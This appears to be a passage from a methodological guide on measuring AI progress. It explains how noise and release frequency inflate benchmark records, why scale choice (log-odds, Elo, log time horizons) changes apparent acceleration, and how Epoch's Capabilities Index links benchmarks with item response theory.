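The running maximum tends to rise as more models are tested, even if none is better than the first, because high scores come partly from luck as well as ability. Suppose n models have the same ability, and random noise with a standard deviation of s affects each measured score. The best score stays low only if all n scores are low, which becomes less likely as n grows. If the noise is normally distributed, the best score will on average exceed the models' true ability by about 1.16s for 5 models, 1.54s for 10 and 2.25s for 50.

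Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on the ECI is 6.4 points wide. A 90% interval covers about 3.3 standard deviations, so s is roughly 2 points, and the best of ten equally able models would score about 3 points too high. That is almost as large as GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2-point gain over the previous record in April 2026, one of the largest in the series. The real effect is probably smaller, because the models take many of the same tests, and errors that affect all of them equally don't change their ranking.

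If equally able models arrive at a constant rate, noise in their scores looks like slowing progress. With five models a year, the record is on average 1.16s above their true ability after one year, 1.54s after two and 1.74s after three. It rises by 0.38s in the second year and 0.20s in the third, so the curve flattens as if it were approaching a ceiling.

A sudden increase in the number of models has the opposite effect. If five models arrive in the first year, five in the second and 40 in the third, the total goes from 5 to 10 to 50. The expected record then rises by 0.38s in the second year and 0.71s in the third, which looks like acceleration. An increase in noise can do the same, because a larger s raises the latest records more than the early ones. METR's recent time horizons carry this risk because their error margins are so wide.

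The problem is milder when models are really improving, because old models are too weak to set a record by luck and only the few near the frontier can. If the number of these models and the noise both stay constant, every record is too high by roughly the same amount, and the slope is still correct. An analyst should therefore check whether, and by how much, the number of near-frontier models changed during the period.

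Some of the inflation occurs before the running maximum is computed. For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's highest score across reasoning settings and providers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. This is a reasonable way to measure a model at its best, but it gives a model run at five settings more chances of a lucky score than a model run at one. Epoch's data include at least five settings for Claude Opus 4.6.

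The simplest correction is to rerun each new record holder and use the second score, which isn't affected by luck in the first run. If rerunning is too expensive, the analyst can compare the record series with the named releases, which are included whether or not they set a record. If only the record series shows a speed-up, noise or release frequency may explain it.

### Why the number of records says little

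Counting how often the record falls is an unreliable way to measure progress, because records fall even without progress. If n scores are independent draws from one distribution, the first is a record by definition, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, and the third has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is 2.3 for 5 models, 2.9 for 10 and 4.5 for 50.

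At a steady rate of releases, these records become rarer over time. If the total number of models doubles every year, though, each year brings about 0.7 new records on average. A growing industry could therefore report records at a regular pace without making better models.

The actual count is far above this baseline. In July 2026, when the index covered 168 models, Epoch AI found that 17 models had led it since GPT-4 lost the top place. With no progress, 168 models would produce 5.7 records on average. The count therefore supports what the scores already showed, that models improved, but it doesn't measure by how much. A 12-point gain counts as one record if a company achieves it with a single model, but as twelve if the company gets there through twelve smaller improvements. In the September 2026 table, o1-mini's gain of 6.64 points and GPT-5 Pro's gain of 0.29 each count as one record.

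The length of time a model stays on top has the same weakness. By Epoch's count, GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the median lead since then was about seven weeks. The longest leads after GPT-4's were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

That last finding depends on the release date used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 98-day lead for o1 implies a date of March 25, 2025. Epoch's September table gives March 31, which would make the lead 104 days, and the December 2025 edition gives April 9, which would make it 113.

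Epoch also counts any increase as a change of leader, however small, and acknowledges that some fall within the margin of error. Requiring a model to beat the record by at least one point would remove 4 of the 17 changes since GPT-4 in the September table, those by Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. GPT-4's lead would grow to 392 days, and o3 and GPT-5 would have leads of 113 and 103 days. Leads have clearly become shorter since GPT-4, but their exact lengths depend on the minimum increase that counts. Shorter leads don't prove faster progress, because more frequent releases would also shorten them.

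### When old scores change

A model's ECI score may change even when its own data have not, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. Epoch estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulty of all the benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. On an ordinary benchmark, a model's score stays the same unless somebody reruns or regrades the test.

The data behind the index grow quickly. Epoch AI's undated *Overview* page gives a count of 41 benchmarks, and a later count is 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index in July 2026 alone.

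Corrections to old benchmarks also affect the scores. Because of the errors in FrontierMath, Epoch now treats 57% as the highest possible score on the original version of Tiers 1 to 3. It therefore counts a model that solved 30% of the original problems as scoring 30/57, or about 53%.

Here are the scores of five models in three editions of the index.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | July 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
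|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.28 | 142.74 | 142.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.43 | 153.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.75 | 153.31 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | | 161.29 | 161.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 161.00 | 162.48 |

Most of the changes are smaller than the margins of error, but they still affect the order of the top models. GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the first edition and slightly ahead in the other two. The first edition also included models from before 2023, which might explain part of the difference, though Epoch found that adding them hardly affected the rankings.

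Claude Fable 5 gained the record, lost it and regained it within three months, though Epoch reported no change to the model. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Epoch listed Fable 5 first with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. By the July edition GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.29 points, and Epoch's study of leads treated it as the current leader. In September Fable 5 was ahead again.

An analyst should therefore never combine scores from different editions. Combining Fable 5's June score of 161 with GPT-5.5 Pro's September score of 161.71 would remove Fable 5 from the series of records, although it ranks first in both editions. The safe procedure is to download the whole table on one day, save it with the date, and build the series from that copy. Epoch did this for its September analysis, stating the access date and offering the file for download.

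When a new edition comes out, the analyst rebuilds the series from the beginning and compares it with the saved one over the same period. Any difference comes from re-estimation, since both series cover the same models. This comparison became essential in November 2026, when Epoch moved the index to a new statistical method. Without a saved copy from before the change, an analyst who sees a new bend in the curve can't tell whether better models or the new method produced it.

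## Choosing the scale on which scores are compared

A record series shows that scores rose, but the claim that they rose faster this year than last year also requires assuming that a point gained in either year represents the same improvement. That assumption often fails, since moving from 50% to 55% on a benchmark may take much less new ability than moving from 90% to 95%. Speeds at different score levels are comparable only on an interval scale, where one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. It is not obvious that any AI benchmark has such a scale.

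### How a change of scale changes acceleration

Let y be the record on one scale and z = g(y) the same record on another, where g is any smooth function that keeps the models in the same order. It might turn minutes into the logarithm of minutes, for example. The speed on the new scale is

z' = g'(y) y'

and the acceleration is

z'' = g'(y) y'' + g''(y) (y')²

The first term is the original acceleration, multiplied by how much the new scale stretches that part of the range. The second term comes only from the curvature of the new scale and grows with the square of the speed. Because g' is positive, z' always has the same sign as y', so no change of scale can turn progress into decline. A change of scale can, however, change the sign of acceleration. If y is slowing down, z still speeds up whenever g''/g' is larger than −y''/(y')². If y rises at a constant speed, any acceleration in z comes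 from the choice of scale.

Suppose the ability of a series of models rises by one log-odds unit every six months. The log-odds of a success rate p are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | | 0.14 |
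| 0.5 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 20 |

In raw scores, progress accelerates across the first three models and slows across the last three. In log-odds, its speed is constant at two units a year. In odds, each gain is 2.7 times the one before, so progress accelerates throughout. The six models rank in the same order on all three scales.

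When log-odds rise at a constant speed v, the score rises at p(1 − p)v. If v is 2 log-odds units a year, that is 50 points a year at a score of 50%, 21 points at 12% and 9.5 points at 95%. The acceleration of the score is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)v², which is positive below 50% and negative above it. Gains in percentage points can therefore shrink even when gains in log-odds grow. If a score of 88% rose by 1 log-odds unit and then by 1.2, it would reach 95% and then 98.5%, and the gain in points would fall from 7 to about 3.

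### Floors, ceilings and saturation

Scores on real benchmarks flatten near the floor and ceiling for the same reason. Converting them to log-odds stretches both ends, but it also magnifies the errors there. On a 100-task benchmark, going from 50 to 51 correct answers adds 0.04 log-odds units, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70, so one lucky answer near the top raises the log-odds as much as about 17 in the middle.

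The conversion also requires the true floor and ceiling, which are rarely 0% and 100%. Guessing earns 20% on a test with five options per question, and faulty questions put the highest honest score below 100%. The corrected log-odds are

ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score))

The records on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a guessing floor of 25%, show how much the choice of ceiling matters. They were 86.4% in 2023, 88.7% in 2024 and 90.2% in 2025. Errors in the test suggest a ceiling of about 93%, but this estimate is rough, so the table also gives results for two other ceilings.

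| Assumed ceiling | Gain in log-odds, 2023 to 2024 | Gain in log-odds, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 93% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 91% | 0.73 | 1.08 |

Progress slowed, held steady or accelerated, depending on the assumed ceiling. No formula can recover information that a saturated test doesn't provide, so it is better to drop scores this close to the ceiling and switch to a harder benchmark. A practical check is to move the assumed ceiling by a point or two and see whether the conclusion changes.

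### Ratings from paired comparisons

Some evaluations have no tasks with right answers. A person compares the answers of two models and picks the better one, or two programs play each other. The usual scale for such results is Elo, a rating system from chess. The chance that A beats B is

1/(1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 200 and 300 or 2,900 and 3,000. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and one log-odds unit is about 174 points.

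This makes Elo an interval scale for winning. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in the forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the strengths behind the ratings also have a true zero. A player of zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Elo is a logarithm of strength, so a player whose strength grows exponentially gains rating points at a constant rate.

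But the size of a rating gap also depends on how well the judge can tell the contestants apart. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so she gets a much higher rating. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose between them almost at random, so their ratings will be close. Similarly, if voters on a chat leaderboard find it harder to tell good answers apart as models improve, the gaps between new records shrink even if the models improve as fast as before.

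### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is based on how long a skilled person needs for a task, a quantity that exists outside the benchmark. Estimating the horizon takes five steps.

1. Time people on each task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, generally under the same instructions as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours, for example, is 2 hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no valid times and used an expert's value, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
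2. Run the AI agent on every task several times, currently six, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Give each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks doesn't dominate the result.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the agent's results. The predicted success rate on a task of human length t is 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), and the fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.
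5. Read off the horizon. At t = h the curve passes through 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.59. With that slope, the curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

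The choice of threshold can change which models set records. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in the same month as Opus 4.6, has a 50% horizon of only 6.4 hours but an 80% horizon of 90 minutes. Its curve is steeper, so it sets a record at 80% but not at 50%. The intervals overlap heavily, so the models' order is uncertain at both thresholds.

METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace. This differs from the time the AI can work on its own, because agents usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed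 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have a ceiling too, since the suite contains few long tasks. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The long tasks also have the weakest human data. METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of at least eight hours, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

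The shape of the curve matters most where tasks are scarce. For METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

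### Why the horizon goes on a logarithmic axis

Horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the history would lie flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis. A better reason to use a logarithmic axis is that the horizon h enters the fitted curve only as ln h. If all models have the same slope β, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 2^β on every task, so equal steps on the logarithmic axis are equal steps in log-odds. METR tested a version of the curve with one common slope, and it predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the standard version, which has a separate slope for each model.

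Errors in the human times are another reason to use a logarithmic scale, because they act as multipliers. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The times also depend on who does the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, on code issues from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If faster people had set all the task lengths, every horizon would shrink by roughly the same factor, which would move the whole line down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

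An exponential trend is a straight line on this axis, and only superexponential growth, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, curves upward.

Some readers suspect that this is circular, because analysts assume that log task length is the natural scale of competence and then find that competence rises in a straight line on it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* replied that the trend had lasted six years and that other data sets had reproduced it. That is a fair defence of the trend, since the fit doesn't use release dates and the line could have bent, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the axis are equal steps in ability.

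Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 AI models with a flexible curve that lets difficulty for AI rise at different rates over different task lengths. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Elsewhere it was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart.

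To check the new curve, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their two statistical models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. If ability rises steadily, a horizon calculated with the new curve climbs quickly through the flat range and more slowly after it, which would look like acceleration followed by a slowdown.

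They also plotted each model's ability on the log-odds scale, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published log-horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show the speed of progress on its tasks more reliably than it shows each model's horizon in minutes.

### The objection that scores give order but not distance

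Log-odds, Elo ratings and log-horizons have fairly consistent units for success on a given set of contests or tasks, but Lewis argues that none of them has consistent units for AI capability itself. Inferring capability from a score depends on two relationships, one between the score and the skill the test measures, and the other between that skill and general capability. Even if these relationships are loose, a model that scores higher is probably better, but measuring how much better requires both to be close to laws. A sprint time measures a footballer's speed exactly, and faster players tend to be better, but the gap between two players' sprint times doesn't show how much better one is at football.

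If time horizons measured capability directly, the move from Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would, oddly, be a larger gain than all earlier progress in AI combined, at 7.1 hours. Lewis notes that any exponential behaves this way. If the doubling time is six months, the gain of the last seven months always exceeds everything before it. He suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponentially growing horizons, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better measure. But he grants that one could still treat hours as the true measure of capability, and the data fit both readings.

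Log-odds have a similar weakness because the distances between scores depend on an assumed S-shaped curve. Lewis points to a test by Ho and colleagues, who replaced that curve in their capability index with a clipped straight line and found almost the same fit (R² of 0.864 and 0.868). The fits were too close to choose between the two curves, which assign different distances to the same scores.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, makes a related point with FrontierMath. If a model gains 20 percentage points on a set of 300 problems, it has solved 60 more of them. That could be because it is much better at mathematics, or because it has learned one new skill that 60 similar problems require.

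So the question of whether AI capability is accelerating may have no answer. We can compare speeds without an interval scale when two groups of models cross the same range, such as 40% to 60%, because the group that takes less time is faster on every scale. This is why the lag between two companies, in months, is a robust measure. But the frontier crosses each range only once, so anyone who claims that it has sped up is comparing the time it took to cross two different ranges, and has to say how large each one is.

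### How far the replies succeed

One reply is to use a scale that measures something real, such as human time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, praises the time horizon for comparing very different tasks in this common unit, and takes the clear trend as a sign that it measures something real. He adds that human time can't explain everything, since some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and others the reverse. It also works less well in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding tasks.

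The other candidate is money. Lewis calls economic measures the least bad because people care about them directly. One reader of the essay agreed that revenue is a good number, but noted that extrapolating it would give Anthropic as much revenue as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Using real units makes the speed of progress meaningful but doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and it can lag behind a model's abilities by months or years.

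Forecasts can avoid the objection. A prediction that the 50% horizon will pass 16 hours by a certain date doesn't need an interval scale, because the date is the same whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. Comparisons with human reference points don't need one either. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that language models overtook good 13-to-14-year-old students in 2023 and 2024 wherever a comparison was feasible, and this claim requires only that scores can be ranked. There is also some reason to trust a scale on which a straight line keeps predicting well. METR found that the trend of 2023 to 2025, fitted without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. That supports using log-horizons to forecast horizons, but it doesn't show how much a longer horizon is worth.

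The remaining reply is that different scales agree. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy pointed out that the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons correlate at 0.85. Another reader argued that the two measure the same thing in different units, so that steady gains on the index are the same as exponential gains in hours. This explains why growth looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other, and Lewis largely agrees. But he doubts that a bend in both curves counts as two pieces of evidence, because both measures join easier, older tests to harder, newer ones and could share a distortion where the tests are joined.

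The objection therefore holds against claims about capability in general, but it is much weaker against claims about a specific quantity, such as the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks or the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

### Choosing and reporting a scale

Analysts should choose a scale that fits the question before they look for a bend, because choosing it afterwards can produce almost any bend. Hours or dollars suit questions about work or money, on a logarithmic scale if errors are multiplicative. Log-odds with a corrected floor and ceiling suit a single benchmark with right and wrong answers, and Elo-type ratings suit human preferences. Raw percentages are good enough for ranking models and for finding the day a record passed a threshold.

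A claim about speed should include the scale, as in "the record on this benchmark rose by two log-odds units a year". A claim about acceleration should also include the result on a second defensible scale. If the sign of the acceleration differs between the two scales, the data support only claims about the order of the scores.

It also helps to say how distorted the scale would have to be to account for a change in pace. Epoch's index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. For the true pace to have stayed constant, a point gained after April 2024 would have to represent only about half as much progress as a point gained before it. That is possible, but the distortion would be large, and a critic should explain its source. By contrast, a rise from 14 to 15 points a year would disappear if later points represented 7% less progress, and current benchmarks can't rule out a distortion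 that small.

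## Joining many benchmarks into one long series

Most benchmarks saturate too soon to show whether a trend has changed. To get a longer series, analysts link benchmarks of different difficulty using models that have scores on more than one of them.

The ECI joins benchmarks into one series using item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

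### The model behind the index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The log-odds of the score equal a(C − D), so dividing them by a gives C − D, the distance between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

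Suppose the slope is 1. A model that scores 73% on a benchmark with D = 0 has log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1. A second model scores 27% on a benchmark with D = 3. Its log-odds are −1, so its capability is 2. The second model is stronger but scored lower because its benchmark was much harder. It would have scored 88% on the first benchmark, while the first model would have scored only 12% on the second.

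The slope also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Epoch compares WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual data sets, with ARC-AGI, the original set of abstract puzzles in the ARC series. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. The last row of the table uses the record's rate of increase since September 2024, which is 14 points a year.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
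|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time the record takes to rise that far | 2.5 years | 11 months |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but the record soon passes through its range, while a shallow one lasts longer but measures each model's ability less precisely.

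### How shared models link two benchmarks

A benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the scores of models that have also taken other tests. Suppose an old benchmark has D = 0 and a = 1, and two models scored 73% and 88% on it, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. Both then take a new, harder benchmark, along with a third model that is too strong for the old benchmark. The table shows two possible sets of results.

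| | Old benchmark | New benchmark, case A | New benchmark, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (C = 1) | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| Model 2 (C = 2) | 88% | 27% | 27% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 73% | 73% |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Capability of model 3 | | 4 | 3 |

In case A, the log-odds of models 1 and 2 on the new benchmark are −2 and −1. The slope is therefore 1 per unit of capability, and the log-odds would reach zero at a capability of 3, which is the benchmark's difficulty. In case B, the log-odds are −3 and −1, so the slope is 2 and the difficulty is 2.5.

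Model 3 scores 73% in both cases, but its gain over model 2 is 2 units in case A and 1 unit in case B. A seven-point difference in one weak model's score doubles the apparent progress at the frontier.

A real index reduces this risk by using many shared models and excluding models with too few informative results. To enter the ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the framework, required results on at least four benchmarks. When they relaxed that rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models received implausibly high or low ones.

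### Fitting everything at once

In practice, no benchmark's difficulty is known in advance, so the capabilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated together. Ho and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources. Fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score.
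2. They set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1 as starting values.
3. A program adjusted all the values together to make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty on large values kept the estimates stable.
4. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

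Step 4 is necessary because the predicted scores depend only on a(C − D). Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Fixing two values removes this ambiguity and leaves 253 unknowns to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

For the public index, Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the paper these models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 ECI points. Different reference scores would change the number of points the record gains per year, but not the ratio between two speeds, because the same factor multiplies both.

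A Bayesian version has since replaced this method. It produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. Both versions use only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so neither can have built a trend or a bend into the results.

### How certain the values are

Epoch's earlier intervals came from a bootstrap, which it still uses for its indices of single subjects, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws a model's benchmark results at random, so that some can appear twice and others not at all, and estimates the model's capability each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles of about 10,000 such estimates are the ends of the 90% interval. For a model with only four results, each redraw has a 32% chance of omitting any particular one, so the interval is wide if the model's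 estimated capability depends heavily on a single benchmark.

The general index now takes its intervals directly from the Bayesian fit, which also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The noise is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%, but the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks, so very high and very low scores are still weak evidence of capability. If the noise at 50% is ten percentage points, the uncertainty (one standard deviation) in a model's capability is about 1.9 ECI points for a score of 50% on ARC-AGI and 4.4 points for a score of 95%. On WeirdML, where the slope is shallower, the uncertainty is 5 points even for a score of 50%.

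The two anchor models have no interval because the scale defines their values. Every other interval describes a position relative to them, so an error in the measured gap between the anchors affects every other model's score. If the true gap were 10% larger than the measured one, a model at 162 should be at about 161.

### What supports the method

Ho and colleagues first checked how well one number per model could reproduce the scores. The predictions explained on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

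The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks models where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The paper also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, in which strong coding goes with weaker vision and mathematics. A single index hides such differences, and a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

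A stronger check used METR's time-horizon tasks, which were not among the index's 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

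The fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon for GPT-5 is about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes. A doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a 5-point gain roughly doubled the horizon when the index was launched.

The researchers also removed benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times. The median speed of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark also had very little effect.

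Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and two of the five authors work there. But the code is public, so outsiders can repeat the fit with their own choice of benchmarks.

The researchers think the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. This can make the first models that do well on such a benchmark look too strong until later results correct the estimate.

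### What the assumed curve can distort

The logistic curve determines how much capability a given gain in score represents, which is another form of the interval-scale problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though it grants that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. Whether those jumps are equal depends on the choice of curve, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which Ho and colleagues also tried, fits the scores about as well.

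The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve could affect a test for acceleration. Suppose three successive record holders score 50%, 70% and 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the straight line, the two gains are equal. On the logistic curve, they are 0.85 and 1.35 units, so progress appears to have sped up because the second gain is about 60% larger.

In a long series this error should mostly cancel out, because the record passes through the bottom, middle and top of each curve as it moves from one benchmark to the next. The wrong curve therefore makes gains too large in some months and too small in others. It can bend the trend lastingly only if something about the benchmarks themselves changes partway through the series.

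### When new benchmarks differ from old ones

Benchmarks have changed along with the models because designers want tests that are hard for current models and that separate one model from another. More than half of the benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' study came out in 2024 or 2025, when the index shows progress speeding up. The older ones mostly test reading, common sense and school knowledge. Many of the newer ones test programming, hard mathematics or multistep work on a computer, which reasoning models are especially good at.

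A change in the mix of benchmarks can create a bend in the index even if no skill improves faster than before. Suppose models steadily gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. If knowledge has 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%, the index rises by 7 points a year. If the weights are then swapped, it rises by 13 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast, which is the same speed-up that Epoch found around April 2024. The real index doesn't use fixed weights, but it can shift in the same direction when new benchmarks measure different skills.

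Errors in the slopes could have a similar effect. If newer benchmarks are steeper than older ones, the fit may not fully correct for it. The penalty in the original method pulled every slope toward zero. The Bayesian method pulls them toward a common value instead, which matters most for benchmarks with few results. If a benchmark's true slope is 0.21 but the estimate is 0.17, the fit would treat a rise from 20% to 80% as a gain of 16 points instead of 13, and overstate the speed by about a quarter. Slope errors alone could explain the whole speed-up only if the estimated slopes of the newer benchmarks were about half their true values and those of the older ones were correct. An error that large seems unlikely, but slope errors and a changed mix could each account for part of the bend.

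Epoch's checks don't settle the matter. Removing benchmarks at random leaves the same shift from old to new benchmarks in nearly every sample, and the published result concerns the average speed, not the bend. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications with ones they don't. Models were only 0.12 units stronger on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress at the average speed, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread gaming of the popular tests. But the comparison included only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it can't show whether the tests before and after that date measure the same thing.

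The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. If it had always leaned by the same amount, the bias would not create a bend in the index, which could still show whether progress on those skills had sped up.

Many results on older benchmarks come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch supplements them with its own tests and independent leaderboards. If all developers inflated their scores on a benchmark equally, the fit would mostly underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and its estimates of the models' capabilities would hardly change.

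### Indices with a fixed subject

One answer to the changing mix is to measure a narrower skill throughout. For its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch built one index for mathematics and another for WeirdML. Unlike the general ECI, they use results on single questions or tasks, which is how item response theory normally works. Each question i has its own difficulty and slope:

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a_i(C − D_i)))

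This also avoids a flaw that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their method uses only the average score on each benchmark, because question-level results don't exist for many of them. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions therefore count as one score, and so do the few dozen problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the models' answers stayed the same. This doesn't happen when the method uses results on individual questions.

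The mathematics index joins MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems from 2021; OTIS Mock AIME, a practice competition; and FrontierMath. It holds the subject constant, but errors in the slopes can still affect it because it links older, easier questions to newer, harder ones. WeirdML avoids the linking problem because it is a single benchmark with a wide range, but it covers one narrow kind of work. The two indices are most useful together. Epoch found a speed-up in mathematics but not on WeirdML.

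Epoch also publishes versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Each version takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from a joint fit and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks in that field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does better on mathematics than its overall results would suggest. These scores are easy to mistake for measures of progress in each field.

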